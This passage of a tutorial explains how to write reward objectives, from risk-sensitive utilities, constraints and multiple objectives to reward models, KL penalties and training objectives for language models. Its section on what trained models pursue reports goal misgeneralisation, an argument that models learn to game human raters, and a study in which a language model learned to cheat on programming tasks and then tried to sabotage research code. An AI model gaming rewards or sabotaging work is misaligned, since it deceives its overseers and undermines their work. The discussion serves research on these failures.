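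A designer can keep the attitude to risk constant by replacing the average over next states in the Bellman equation with a certainty equivalent at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) study this recursive version. The resulting policy doesn't depend on the date, but with a discount factor below 1 it no longer maximises the expected utility of the total return.

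### Recording the reward so far

Under most other concave utilities, past rewards do affect the best choice. If utility is the square root of the total, a robot with no points prefers the sure 5, because √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is ½√11 ≈ 1.66. A robot that already has 20 points prefers the gamble, because ½√31 + ½√20 ≈ 5.02 and the safe choice gives √25 = 5. Economists measure risk aversion by the ratio −u″/u′. This ratio is always α for exponential utility, but for √x it is 1/(2x), which shrinks as the total x grows.

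The robot therefore has to know its total so far. Once the state includes that total, τ, any increasing function f of the return becomes an ordinary sum of rewards. Schröer and Katoen replace a reward of a by

f(τ + a) − f(τ)

and then add a to τ. This is the earlier construction that works for any utility, except that the designer has to record only one number instead of the whole history. For the square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 to a robot with nothing and 0.53 to a robot with 20 points.

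With a discount, the record has to express past rewards in present units. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls it the stock, c, and updates it by

c′ = (c + r) / γ

At γ = 0.9, 3 points earned at the first step become a stock of 3.33 at the second, because a point earned at the second step counts for only 0.9. At every step t, the stock plus the return still to come equals the sum of the starting stock and the whole return, divided by γ^t. If this division doesn't change how the designer ranks gambles, the robot can choose well by looking only at its state and its stock. The ranking stays the same with square-root utility. With exponential utility it can change when γ is below 1, as the change of mind at step 11 showed, so the robot must also keep track of the time step.

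The designer can use the starting stock to specify a target return. If she wants a return of 12, she can set the stock to −12 and reward the robot for ending with a stock close to zero. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* applies this method to the video game Pong, where a single trained agent reaches different requested scores. Abel and Ho mention that the method can also express goals such as keeping a total within a range. An expected return cannot express such a goal, because more points always increase it.

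The planner in that work stores the whole distribution of returns for each state and stock, not only the average. This lets it optimise some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, even when ordinary dynamic programming also has the stock. If the planner stored distributions without the stock, it could optimise only what ordinary dynamic programming already can.

The main drawback of adding the running total to the state is that it multiplies the number of states. If a robot with eight states can have any whole-number total from −100 to 100, it has up to 1,608 combinations of state and total. Discounted totals are not whole numbers, so a designer would have to round them to use a table, or use a neural network that generalises between neighbouring values. A designer who accepts exponential utility and no discount doesn't need to track the total.

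### Variance penalties and tail risk

A designer may instead keep the average and subtract a penalty for the spread around it, since two systems with the same average can differ in spread. Schröer and Katoen compare two versions of a web server that retries a database call until it succeeds. Both take 2 seconds on average, but adding a cache lowers the variance of the running time from 2 to 0.75.

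Penalising variance can have strange results, however. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random first reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both first rewards are equally likely and the objective is the average total minus λ times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. For λ above 2, the second policy scores higher, even though it gives up a point whenever the first reward is 1. An agent whose utility increases with the total would always choose 1.

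Bowling and colleagues use the example to show that the best policy may depend on past rewards, and they attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that makes rewards Markov. In their view, including the first reward in the state solves the problem. That is enough to recover the best policy, but not the full ranking of policies. At λ = 4, always choosing 1 scores 0.5, and choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between these policies scores 0.5, the same as the worse one. An expected utility would put the coin toss halfway between them, so the variance penalty also violates independence, and adding past rewards to the state can't fix that. The square of the return can be written as a sum of rewards once the state includes the total reward so far, but the variance also subtracts the square of the average return, which depends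 on everything the policy might do.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) avoids the discarded point by measuring only the bad outcomes. Stated for returns, it is the average over a chosen share of worst cases. For the ice with b = 10, the worst fifth of cases averages −11 and the worst half averages

(0.2 × (−11) + 0.3 × 9) / 0.5 = 1

The ice matches the road's 4 only if the owner looks at the worst 80%. With any smaller share, she prefers the road.

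Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a second formula that makes CVaR easier to optimise. In terms of returns, the average of the worst share q is the largest value, over all targets η, of

η − (1/q) × (expected shortfall below η)

For a fixed target, the shortfall depends only on the total return, so the robot can minimise the shortfall if it records its total. The designer then searches for the best target. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the stock for this purpose in 2011.

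A policy that is best for CVaR at the start may not be best halfway through. The worst fifth of all trips differs from the worst fifth of the trips that have gone well so far, so an owner who reevaluates CVaR later may prefer a different policy. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a one-step measure repeatedly.

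Applying the measure at every step, however, can make a trip look worse just because its risk comes in stages. Suppose the ice cracks with probability 0.1, and if it does, the robot fails to get off in time and breaks with probability 0.1. A breakage loses 10 points, and nothing else affects the score. One trip in a hundred ends in a breakage, so the worst fifth of trips averages −0.5 points. Applied step by step, the same measure gives −5 once the ice has cracked and −2.5 for the whole trip. That is five times as bad, even though the owner agreed, when she ranked gambles, to ignore whether a risk comes in one stage or two.

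### Several objectives and one reward

An owner may keep separate scores, for instance for speed, safety and energy use, and want a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate define such a rule as a function that takes the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ of k rewards and ranks all policies. Their Theorem 1 states that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum does:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

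A policy's value under a single reward is a weighted sum of its expected visits to each state and action. If the ranking depends only on the k scores, two policies with identical scores must have the same value. Because the value is linear in the visits, it must then be a linear function of the scores.

John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose the group and each of its members have a utility function, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers all gambles over them. Skalse and Abate extend it to the case where there are infinitely many trajectories and the only gambles considered are those that some policy can produce.

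Outside a few degenerate cases, Theorem 1 excludes four natural rules:

| Rule | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| priority | by the first score, using later scores only to break ties |
| worst case | by the lowest score |
| thresholds | by how many scores reach their targets |
| constraint | by the second score, once the first reaches its target |

No weighted sum of district scores can reproduce the worst-case rule, which ranks routes by their lower district score. Suppose one route gives the northern district 4 points and the southern district 0, a second does the reverse, and a third gives each district 1.5. The rule ranks the third route first. A weighted sum with positive weights never does, because at least one of the unequal routes scores at least as much as a route giving each district 2 points would. Tossing a coin between the unequal routes does even better under the rule, because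 it gives each district an average of 2 points. Expected reward can never rank the coin toss above both routes, because the toss's expected reward is the average of theirs.

Skalse and Abate explain such cases by the agent's need to remember what it has already given each side. But the rule compares expected totals, so tossing a coin every day works as well as remembering, even though one district gets nothing each day. An owner who objects to that wants a rule for the totals within each trajectory, which is an ordinary utility. Her robot then needs to keep a running total for each district instead of tossing a coin. Schröer and Katoen handle a similar case, a cloud-computing bill equal to running time multiplied by memory use, by recording both totals and rewarding each change in their product.

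A priority rule is easier to imitate. If there are only finitely many policies, a large enough weight on the first score ranks the right one highest. Suppose any two of the robot's policies differ by at most 5 points in speed and, unless they are equally safe, by at least one in a million in the probability of an injury. A penalty above 5 million points for an injury then ensures that speed never outweighs safety. But the designer has to know the smallest difference in risk, and penalties of that size make learning from samples very noisy.

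Specialised algorithms exist for the priority and constraint rules. For rules that change smoothly with the scores, Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of the combined score, though they have not tested the method.

### Constraints

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and limits on the expected totals of others. Bowling and colleagues show with four histories that such an objective can violate both independence and continuity. The numbers here are only an illustration with the same structure. A robot turns left or right at two junctions, and its expected safety score must not be negative:

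| History | Base reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 10 | −1 |
| right, left | 8 | −1 |
| left, right | 4 | −1 |
| right, right | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of "right, left" or "right, right". Its average base reward is 4 and its safety score is 0, so it is allowed. "Left, left" breaks the limit, so the designer prefers A. Mixing each option evenly with "right, right" gives an average base reward of 2 for the mixture with A and 5 for the mixture with "left, left". Both mixtures are allowed, so she prefers the one with "left, left". Independence forbids this reversal.

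For continuity, let D be an even chance of "left, right" or "right, right", with a base reward of 2 and a safety score of 0. The designer ranks A above D, and D above "left, left". Any mixture of A with "left, left", however small the chance of the latter, breaks the limit and is worse than D. A alone is better than D, so no break-even chance exists. (The paper names "right, right" as the forbidden history here, but its independence example requires that history to be allowed.)

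The example supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the expected-reward objective is too restrictive, since engineers often work with limits and no reward can express one on its own. The other is that the limit is not a coherent preference. In the reversal, the good safety score of "right, right" offsets the bad one of "left, left", so the rule permits dangerous trips as long as enough safe ones accompany them. An owner who cares about safety on each trip would not accept that.

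Each conclusion is right for some limits. If an insurer cancels the owner's coverage when more than one trip in ten ends in a breakage, the limit restricts which policies she may use, and her preferences among the permitted ones can still satisfy all the axioms. If she came up with the one-in-ten limit herself, it more likely stands in for a trade-off she has not worked out.

A designer who replaces a limit with a penalty may not get the policy that the limit would have produced, as the delivery robot example shows. Without a penalty for breakages, the ice averages 7 points but breaks the robot on a fifth of trips, and the road averages 4 with no breakages. If at most a tenth of trips may end in a breakage, the best policy takes the ice half the time and averages 5.5. Suppose the designer instead sets a penalty per breakage. If the penalty is below 15, the robot always takes the ice and exceeds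 the limit. If it is above 15, the robot always takes the road and never uses the allowed breakages. At exactly 15, every mix of the two routes has the same average, so no penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only best one.

An algorithm that raises w after too many breakages and lowers it after too few can therefore switch back and forth between the two routes. Agnihotri (2025) reports in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that penalty methods often meet constraints poorly or oscillate. The paper develops algorithms that handle the constraints directly, both for long-run averages and for tasks with a fixed end.

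Before choosing such an algorithm, the owner can ask herself whether she would accept breakages on 10.01% of trips in return for twice as many deliveries. If she would, she is willing to trade breakages for deliveries at some rate, and that rate belongs in the reward. If the insurer's contract forbids the trade, she needs the constrained method, and she should also decide whether the limit applies to the average over many trips or to every fleet in every year.

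## Writing the objective for training a language model

The delivery robot's owner decides to train a language model to answer customers' messages. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its replies. The owner needs a reward for this second stage, and most of the questions she faced with the robot arise again in a new form.

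### Tokens as actions

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, spell out how writing a reply fits a Markov decision process. Next to the robot, it looks like this:

| Term | Delivery robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the robot's position | the prompt plus the reply so far |
| Action | take the ice or the road | the next token |
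| Transition | random on the ice | adds the token to the text, with no randomness |
| Policy | a rule for choosing a route | the model's probabilities for the next token |
| Reward | one at every step | usually 0 until the reply ends, then one score |
| Discount factor | the owner's choice | usually 1 |

The objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a prompt from a training collection, y is the model's reply and r(x, y) is the score of the whole reply. With only one reward per reply, a discount would mainly penalise length. At γ = 0.99, a 500-token reply would need a score about 56 times as high as a 100-token reply to count for as much.

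The randomness comes from the choice of prompt and from the model's own sampling, whereas in the robot example it came from the ice and not from the policy. In agent tasks, where the model also runs programs, searches the web or talks with a user over several turns, the tools and the user add more randomness. The transcript may then be an incomplete state. For example, if another program has changed a file since the model last read it, the next result depends on something the transcript doesn't contain.

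### What the full text in the state solves

A language model's state already contains everything it has written, so the owner doesn't have to add a record of the past to it, whereas the spare-part designer had to add past deliveries to the robot's state. For example, she can give a reply 1 point if it mentions the collection deadline, however many times, and 0 otherwise. More generally, she can turn any score of a whole reply into a Markov reward by assigning the score to the last token and 0 to every other token. This works because the last state and the last token together contain the whole reply.

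The designer can therefore skip the tests for memorylessness and additivity, and she doesn't need a reward machine for anything within the reply. Only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given text, so the states also form a tree. As we saw with risk, she can then replace the return with any function of it without adding a running total to the state.

The owner still needs a number for every reply, and the differences between the numbers must match her choices among gambles. A score of the text can't reflect what the text leaves out, such as whether the customer found the parcel afterwards. It also can't encode a preference about the probabilities themselves, such as wanting the model to vary its replies to the same question.

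Learning is also hard because there are too many possible texts to list their values in a table. With about 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are roughly 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. A single score at the end also doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. The policy gradient deals with both problems by sampling replies and making all the tokens in a high-scoring reply more likely.

### Rewards from comparisons

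Few people could say whether a reply deserves 6.2 or 6.8 points, but most can say which of two replies they like better. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and produces a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

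P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

If two replies have equal scores, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1 point, the higher-scoring reply wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 points, about 88%. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the formula from a model of noisy judgement. Each person has a utility for each reply, adds a new random error to each utility at every comparison, and picks the reply with the higher total. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, their difference gives exactly this formula.

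Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If one reply beat another in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 9, or about 2.2 points. As before, comparisons can't determine a constant added to every score, but here the constant is harmless because each reply receives exactly one score.

The scale of these scores is a more serious concern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities get their scale from choices among gambles, while Bradley–Terry scores get theirs from how consistently people choose. Suppose a reply with an obvious spelling mistake loses to a clean one 99% of the time, a gap of 4.6 points. A reply with the wrong collection date loses to a correct one only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.4 points, because many people don't notice the error. A model that maximises the expected score would produce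 eleven replies with wrong dates to avoid one with a spelling mistake, even though the comparisons rank each pair of replies correctly. The owner can ask experts to make the comparisons, or ask people directly how many spelling mistakes are as bad as one wrong date.

Pooling the answers of several people can also leave no consistent ranking. Suppose three people compare replies A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Under the formula, the winner of each pair would have to score ln 2 higher than the loser. These gaps add up to 3 ln 2 around the cycle, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to 0. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, which is also what it would give if all three people were indifferent between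 the replies.

Dong and colleagues connect this to how much detail the reward model can distinguish. A model that treats B and C as the same reply never encounters the cycle but loses information, while a more detailed model keeps that information and encounters more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three sets of human ratings, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit. With unlimited data, extra detail could not make the best possible fit worse, because the scoring step need not use it. The result therefore probably reflects the difficulty of fitting a detailed model. More detail also wouldn't remove the disagreement among the raters.

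### Judging decisions or results

The formula also assumes that people compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this assumption for comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Suppose one video clip shows the delivery robot moving two steps along the road towards the customer, and another shows it moving two steps away. Each clip contains two step penalties, so both have a total reward of −2. The formula therefore predicts that viewers are equally likely to prefer either clip, although most would surely prefer the first.

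Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how much a piece of behaviour lowers the return that the agent could still have achieved. Without randomness, it is

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The clip that moves forward has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, since the robot has spent two steps and needs two more to get back. If regrets replace rewards in the formula, viewers prefer the forward clip about 98% of the time.

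In a grid-world task with human volunteers, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward, and rewards fitted on the assumption that people judge by regret led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the case where people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by total reward. The engineers then obtain a number for each action that is 0 if the action is best and negative otherwise. If these numbers are exact, maximising their sum still gives the best policy, because the sum can't exceed 0 and reaches 0 only if every action is best.

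The two models of judgement agree when both behaviours start in the same state, end permanently and involve no randomness in between. Two complete replies to the same prompt seem to meet all three conditions, so this objection to the usual formula doesn't apply to them. The difference matters when people compare parts of replies or the transcripts of agents. One agent may delete a folder without a backup and cause no harm, while another makes a backup first and then fails because a server crashes. Someone who judges results prefers the first transcript, and someone who judges decisions prefers the second. The owner should tell the people she hires whether to judge results or decisions.

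### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can score the model's replies. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes the most common version, in which a reply to a mathematics problem earns 1 if its final answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for one problem is the probability p that the model solves it. Judging whether the check is sound is part of comparing the finished reward with what the designer wants.

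Tests can provide the score for a computer program. A designer may give 1 point only if the program passes every test, or give the fraction of tests it passes. These rewards express different preferences. Suppose one model always writes programs that pass 90% of the tests, and another writes a perfect program 85% of the time and a useless one otherwise. With the fractional reward, the first model has the higher average score, 0.9 to 0.85, even though only the second ever produces a working program for a customer who needs one.

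All-or-nothing scoring matches that customer's utility, but it can be much harder to learn from. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on programming problems under both rewards. They then measured how often a single attempt passed all the tests:

| Reward in training | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 128 succeeds |
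|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| fraction of tests | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| all tests or nothing | 9.2% | 22.7% |

Training on the exact measure of success cut the model's score on that measure by more than half. Training on the fraction raised the score, although the fraction is a worse statement of the goal. The designer should score the finished model by what she wants, as she should when she chooses a discount to help learning.

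### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a term that keeps the model close to the one from which training started:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 only if the two models give every reply the same probability. Zhao and colleagues explain that without the penalty, training may exploit errors in the reward model, produce garbled text or make all replies alike.

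With the extra term, the objective is no longer an expected reward. Suppose "Hello" and "Good morning" are openings worth 1 point each, the starting model uses them equally often, and λ = 1. A model that always writes "Hello", or always writes "Good morning", has a penalty of ln 2 and scores about 0.31. A model that chooses between them by tossing a coin has no penalty and scores 1, whereas an expected utility would give it the average of the other two models' scores, 0.31. The objective therefore violates independence, as it did with the variance penalty. No fixed score for each reply can reproduce it, because the penalty on "Hello" depends on how often the model writes it.

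When rewards differ, the best policy still mixes. It gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / λ )

If "Hello" is worth 1 and "Good morning" is worth 0, the best model outputs "Hello" 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at λ = 0.2. If the objective were expected reward alone, the best model would always output "Hello".

Subramani and colleagues compare ways to state an objective, including one with a similar penalty, which subtracts a function of the policy's action probabilities at each step. That function has to be the same in every state, whereas the language model's penalty depends on the starting model's probabilities, which change with the text. The two penalties are the same if the starting model gives every token the same probability.

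The owner should decide whether the penalty is part of her goal. If she wants varied replies for their own sake, at least some of it is. If she uses the penalty only because she distrusts her reward model, she would drop it once she had a reward model she trusted, and a finished model's closeness to π₀ then has no value to her in itself.

### What an average over prompts hides

The objective also averages over prompts. If half the customers ask about delays and half about refunds, a model that answers both correctly half the time has the same expected reward as one that always gets delays right and refunds wrong. Both score 0.5. The difference appears when the model makes several attempts and a checker picks out a correct one. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k:

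pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With four attempts, the first model scores 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94 on both topics. The second still scores 1 on delays and 0 on refunds, which averages 0.5.

The second model can still be more useful than the first. The owner can use it for questions about delays and send refund questions to a colleague. The first model is wrong half the time on every kind of question, and without a checker nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Pass@k is the right measure only when somebody can easily recognise the correct attempt, for example by running program tests or checking a formal proof.

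A designer can train for pass@k directly. Its gradient is

∇pass@k = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

so at k = 4 a problem with p = 0.1 gets a weight of about 2.9, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.004. Training then has almost no reason to make a model that usually succeeds more reliable.

Some popular algorithms already depart from the plain average, sometimes without their users noticing. GRPO, a widely used form of the policy gradient, samples a group of replies to each prompt, then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, leaving aside some safeguards in the algorithm, this in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. This weights each problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is large for both very hard and very easy problems. Like the plain average, the new objective gives the same total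 score to a model that succeeds half the time on each of two problems and one that always solves the first and never the second.

### Expected reward as a first approximation

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that for tasks with right and wrong answers, the natural objective is the logarithm of p. Developers already use this objective, the log-likelihood, when they train a model to predict text or to label images. The two objectives are related through a standard series. For any z from 0 up to but not including 1,

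log(1 − z) = −(z + z²/2 + z³/3 + …)

Setting z = 1 − p, the chance of failure, gives

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k

where k runs from 1 upwards. The first term is −(1 − p), or p − 1, so maximising it is the same as maximising the expected reward. Each later term contains (1 − p)^k, the chance that k attempts all fail. The log-likelihood thus combines pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

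Taking the gradient turns the terms into a geometric series:

∇log p = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] ∇p = ∇p / p

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore gets a hundred times the weight that expected reward gives it. Stopping after T terms gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which lies between the two. The following weights apply to the gradient of p:

| Success rate p | Expected reward | GRPO | First 16 terms | Log-likelihood |
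|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to the algorithm is small. Suppose the model makes N attempts at a problem and K of them succeed. The simplest policy gradient adds up the gradients of the successful attempts' log-probabilities and divides by N. The new method, MaxRL, divides by K. An average over successful attempts has the expected value ∇p/p, but with probability (1 − p)^N there are none and the update is 0. The expected update is therefore

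(1 − (1 − p)^N) ∇p / p

which is the gradient of the first N terms. (The version in the experiments also subtracts a baseline, which makes it N − 1 terms.) In the ordinary method, more attempts only reduce the noise. Here they also bring the objective closer to the log-likelihood.

The log-likelihood may not be what a designer wants to maximize. It increases by the same amount when the chance of success rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, because both changes double the chance. Among a hundred customers who get one attempt each, the first change helps one more person on average, and the second helps fifty more. A designer with such customers should judge the finished model by its expected reward, but may still train with the log-likelihood if it helps the model learn.

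### Experiments with other objectives

The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) suggest that the method can help. In image classification, where exact log-likelihood training is possible, the ordinary policy gradient barely improved a model that started with a low success rate, while MaxRL came close to exact training once it had enough attempts per image. On a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO, a standard method, with 128. With 16 attempts, it did better than GRPO with 128.

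The largest test used two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four sets of new problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. On a small fixed set of school problems, MaxRL learned more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes through the data. MaxRL works only with scores of 0 and 1.

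Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a formula that also allows scores in between. For each prompt they maximise

(1/β) log E[ exp(β r) ]

which is the exponential certainty equivalent with the sign of the risk parameter reversed. As β grows from 0, the result moves from the average score towards the best one, so the formula seeks risk within a prompt. Across prompts it has the opposite effect, because the method averages the results. At β = 2, success rates of 0.5 and 0.5 are worth 0.72, while rates of 1 and 0 are worth 0.5.

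They trained five models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average results for three of the models, with success on one attempt before the slash and on at least one of 32 attempts after it, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
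| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gains on 32 attempts came with little or no loss on one attempt. At several hundred attempts, models trained with GRPO often did worse than they had before training. The risk-seeking version avoided this for three models but not for the other two.

Bagirov and colleagues maximise the expected best score among k attempts, which they call max@k. On a set of basic programming problems, the best of 128 programs from their model passed 71.0% of the tests on average, compared with 67.3% for the next-best method and 61.9% before training. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the gain was only from 71.0% to 71.8%, and several rival methods did better on single attempts. The language models in all these experiments have at most eight billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the choice of objective matters for the largest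 systems.

### One harmful reply in a million

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one version of the owner's model earns exactly 1.00 on every reply. Another earns 1.01, except that one reply in a million tells a customer to do something dangerous and earns −H. The second version's expected reward is

0.999999 × 1.01 − 0.000001 × H

which exceeds 1.00 as long as H is below about 9,999. If the owner has entered −100 for a dangerous reply because it seemed a very large penalty, training favours the second version. Over a billion replies, it gains ten million points in quality and gives a thousand customers dangerous advice.

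A reward model is unlikely to produce a penalty of 10,000. The two that Zhao and colleagues used gave scores from about −7 to 7 and from about −10 to 10. Comparisons contain little information about larger gaps in score. A gap of 14 points already gives the harmless reply about a 44% chance of winning all of a million comparisons, so even that result would be weak evidence for a larger gap. The owner has to set the penalty for a disaster herself, by deciding how much everyday quality she would give up to avoid one.

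The risk-seeking formula is worse. At β = 2, a dangerous reply contributes exp(−2H), which is practically 0 for any large H, so the second version scores higher no matter how large H is. This objective suits mathematics problems, where a wrong attempt does no harm, but the owner should not use it where a bad reply reaches a customer.

Assigning the right reward to a bad reply is not enough if the model never produces that reply during training. The mathematics training in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 256 problems per update, with 16 attempts at each, for 1,000 updates, or about four million replies. A one-in-a-million failure would occur about four times in such a run. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the policy gradient directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it. This happens less often as the model improves.

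With a strong drift penalty, even a perfectly trained model keeps some of the starting model's failures. Suppose the starting model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand, and that reply scores 10 points below the others. At λ = 2, the value that Zhao and colleagues used for their larger model, the best policy divides the odds of a dangerous reply by e⁵, or about 148, so roughly one reply in 148,000 is still dangerous.

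One method trains a second model to produce bad replies that the language model might still give, then lowers the probability of those replies alongside the usual training. In the first test, the language model had to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which was short enough to calculate the exact probability of offensive words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the new method kept reducing it. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods, so someone who watched only the average would have missed the difference.

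In tests with two small language models and 20,000 training prompts, the method achieved a better trade-off between a high average score and few bad replies than standard training. It made half as many updates to the main model, because the second model used half the samples. Zhao and colleagues expect this advantage to depend on the main model being near the end of its training. They also warn that a capable second model, trained to be harmful, would be dangerous if someone stole it.

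### What the trained model pursues

Even if the owner gets the scores, the penalty and the average right, the trained model won't necessarily aim for a high score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy gradient, the reward determines how strongly each update changes the model's parameters. The model doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, represent it or aim for it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes how the model thinks, and he objects to treating it as the trained agent's utility function.

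Some of the experiments above support the first part of this argument, that training need not produce a model that maximises the objective. Jiang and colleagues gave a learner 100 possible actions. The best was worth 1.0, but the learner initially strongly favoured others worth at most 0.6. Ordinary training settled at a reward of 0.6. They also proved that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely if another action is better than average and the learner chooses it more often.

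In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it is rewarded for. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. Pursuing either the coin or the end of the level had earned full reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

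One reply to Turner's argument is that some systems do aim at reward. A planner that uses the Bellman equation chooses actions by calculating their expected rewards, and AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching for positions with a high estimated chance of winning. Turner's argument concerns agents whose training only reinforces whatever they did before a reward.

By contrast, Ajeya Cotra argued in the same year that training should favour a model that aims for a high score. People who score replies make mistakes, and wherever they do, a model that works out how they score and aims for that will do better than an honest model. Turner's account allows this, but only if the model starts to reason that way at some point, so that a reward can reinforce it. Whether this happens probably depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning and on which tasks it practises.

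In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which they gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a high reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, including attempts to sabotage research code. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Because the rewards were the same in both cases, they cannot by themselves explain why the wider misbehaviour appeared in only one.

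## Checking the reward against what the designer wants

Even if a sum of rewards could express a designer's preferences, the designer may write down the wrong numbers. The robot's owner might enter b = 10 because it is a round figure, forget that her customers mind crushed parcels, or score deliveries from misleading photographs. A better algorithm would only maximize the wrong reward more effectively. The owner can find some of these mistakes with arithmetic before training starts.

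### Reading the exchange rates

Every reward sets rates at which the agent trades one thing for another. In the interview about gambles, the owner named a break-even chance and calculated b from it. She can also go the other way, starting from b and asking whether she endorses the risk it implies. The robot takes the ice whenever the probability q of a breakage is below 5/(10 + b), which is 0.2 at b = 15 and 0.05 at b = 90. This check is useful because many people write rewards without an interview, and a colleague may change a number later.

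Other pairs of outcomes give other rates. Suppose the road is closed and the robot can stay parked for 0 points. It then crosses the ice if q is below 9/(10 + b), which is 0.3 at b = 20. An owner who was content with a limit of one in six when the road was open may be surprised that, under the same reward, the robot will take up to a 30% risk of being lost to make one delivery. If so, changing b alone won't help, because that moves both limits. Lowering the value of a delivery to 7 and raising b to 23 keeps the first limit at one in six and reduces the second to one in five.

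### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this method to published rewards for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount, step length and conditions for ending a trip, so they usually had to write to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of three trips: one where the car stays parked, one where it reaches its destination, and one where it crashes halfway.

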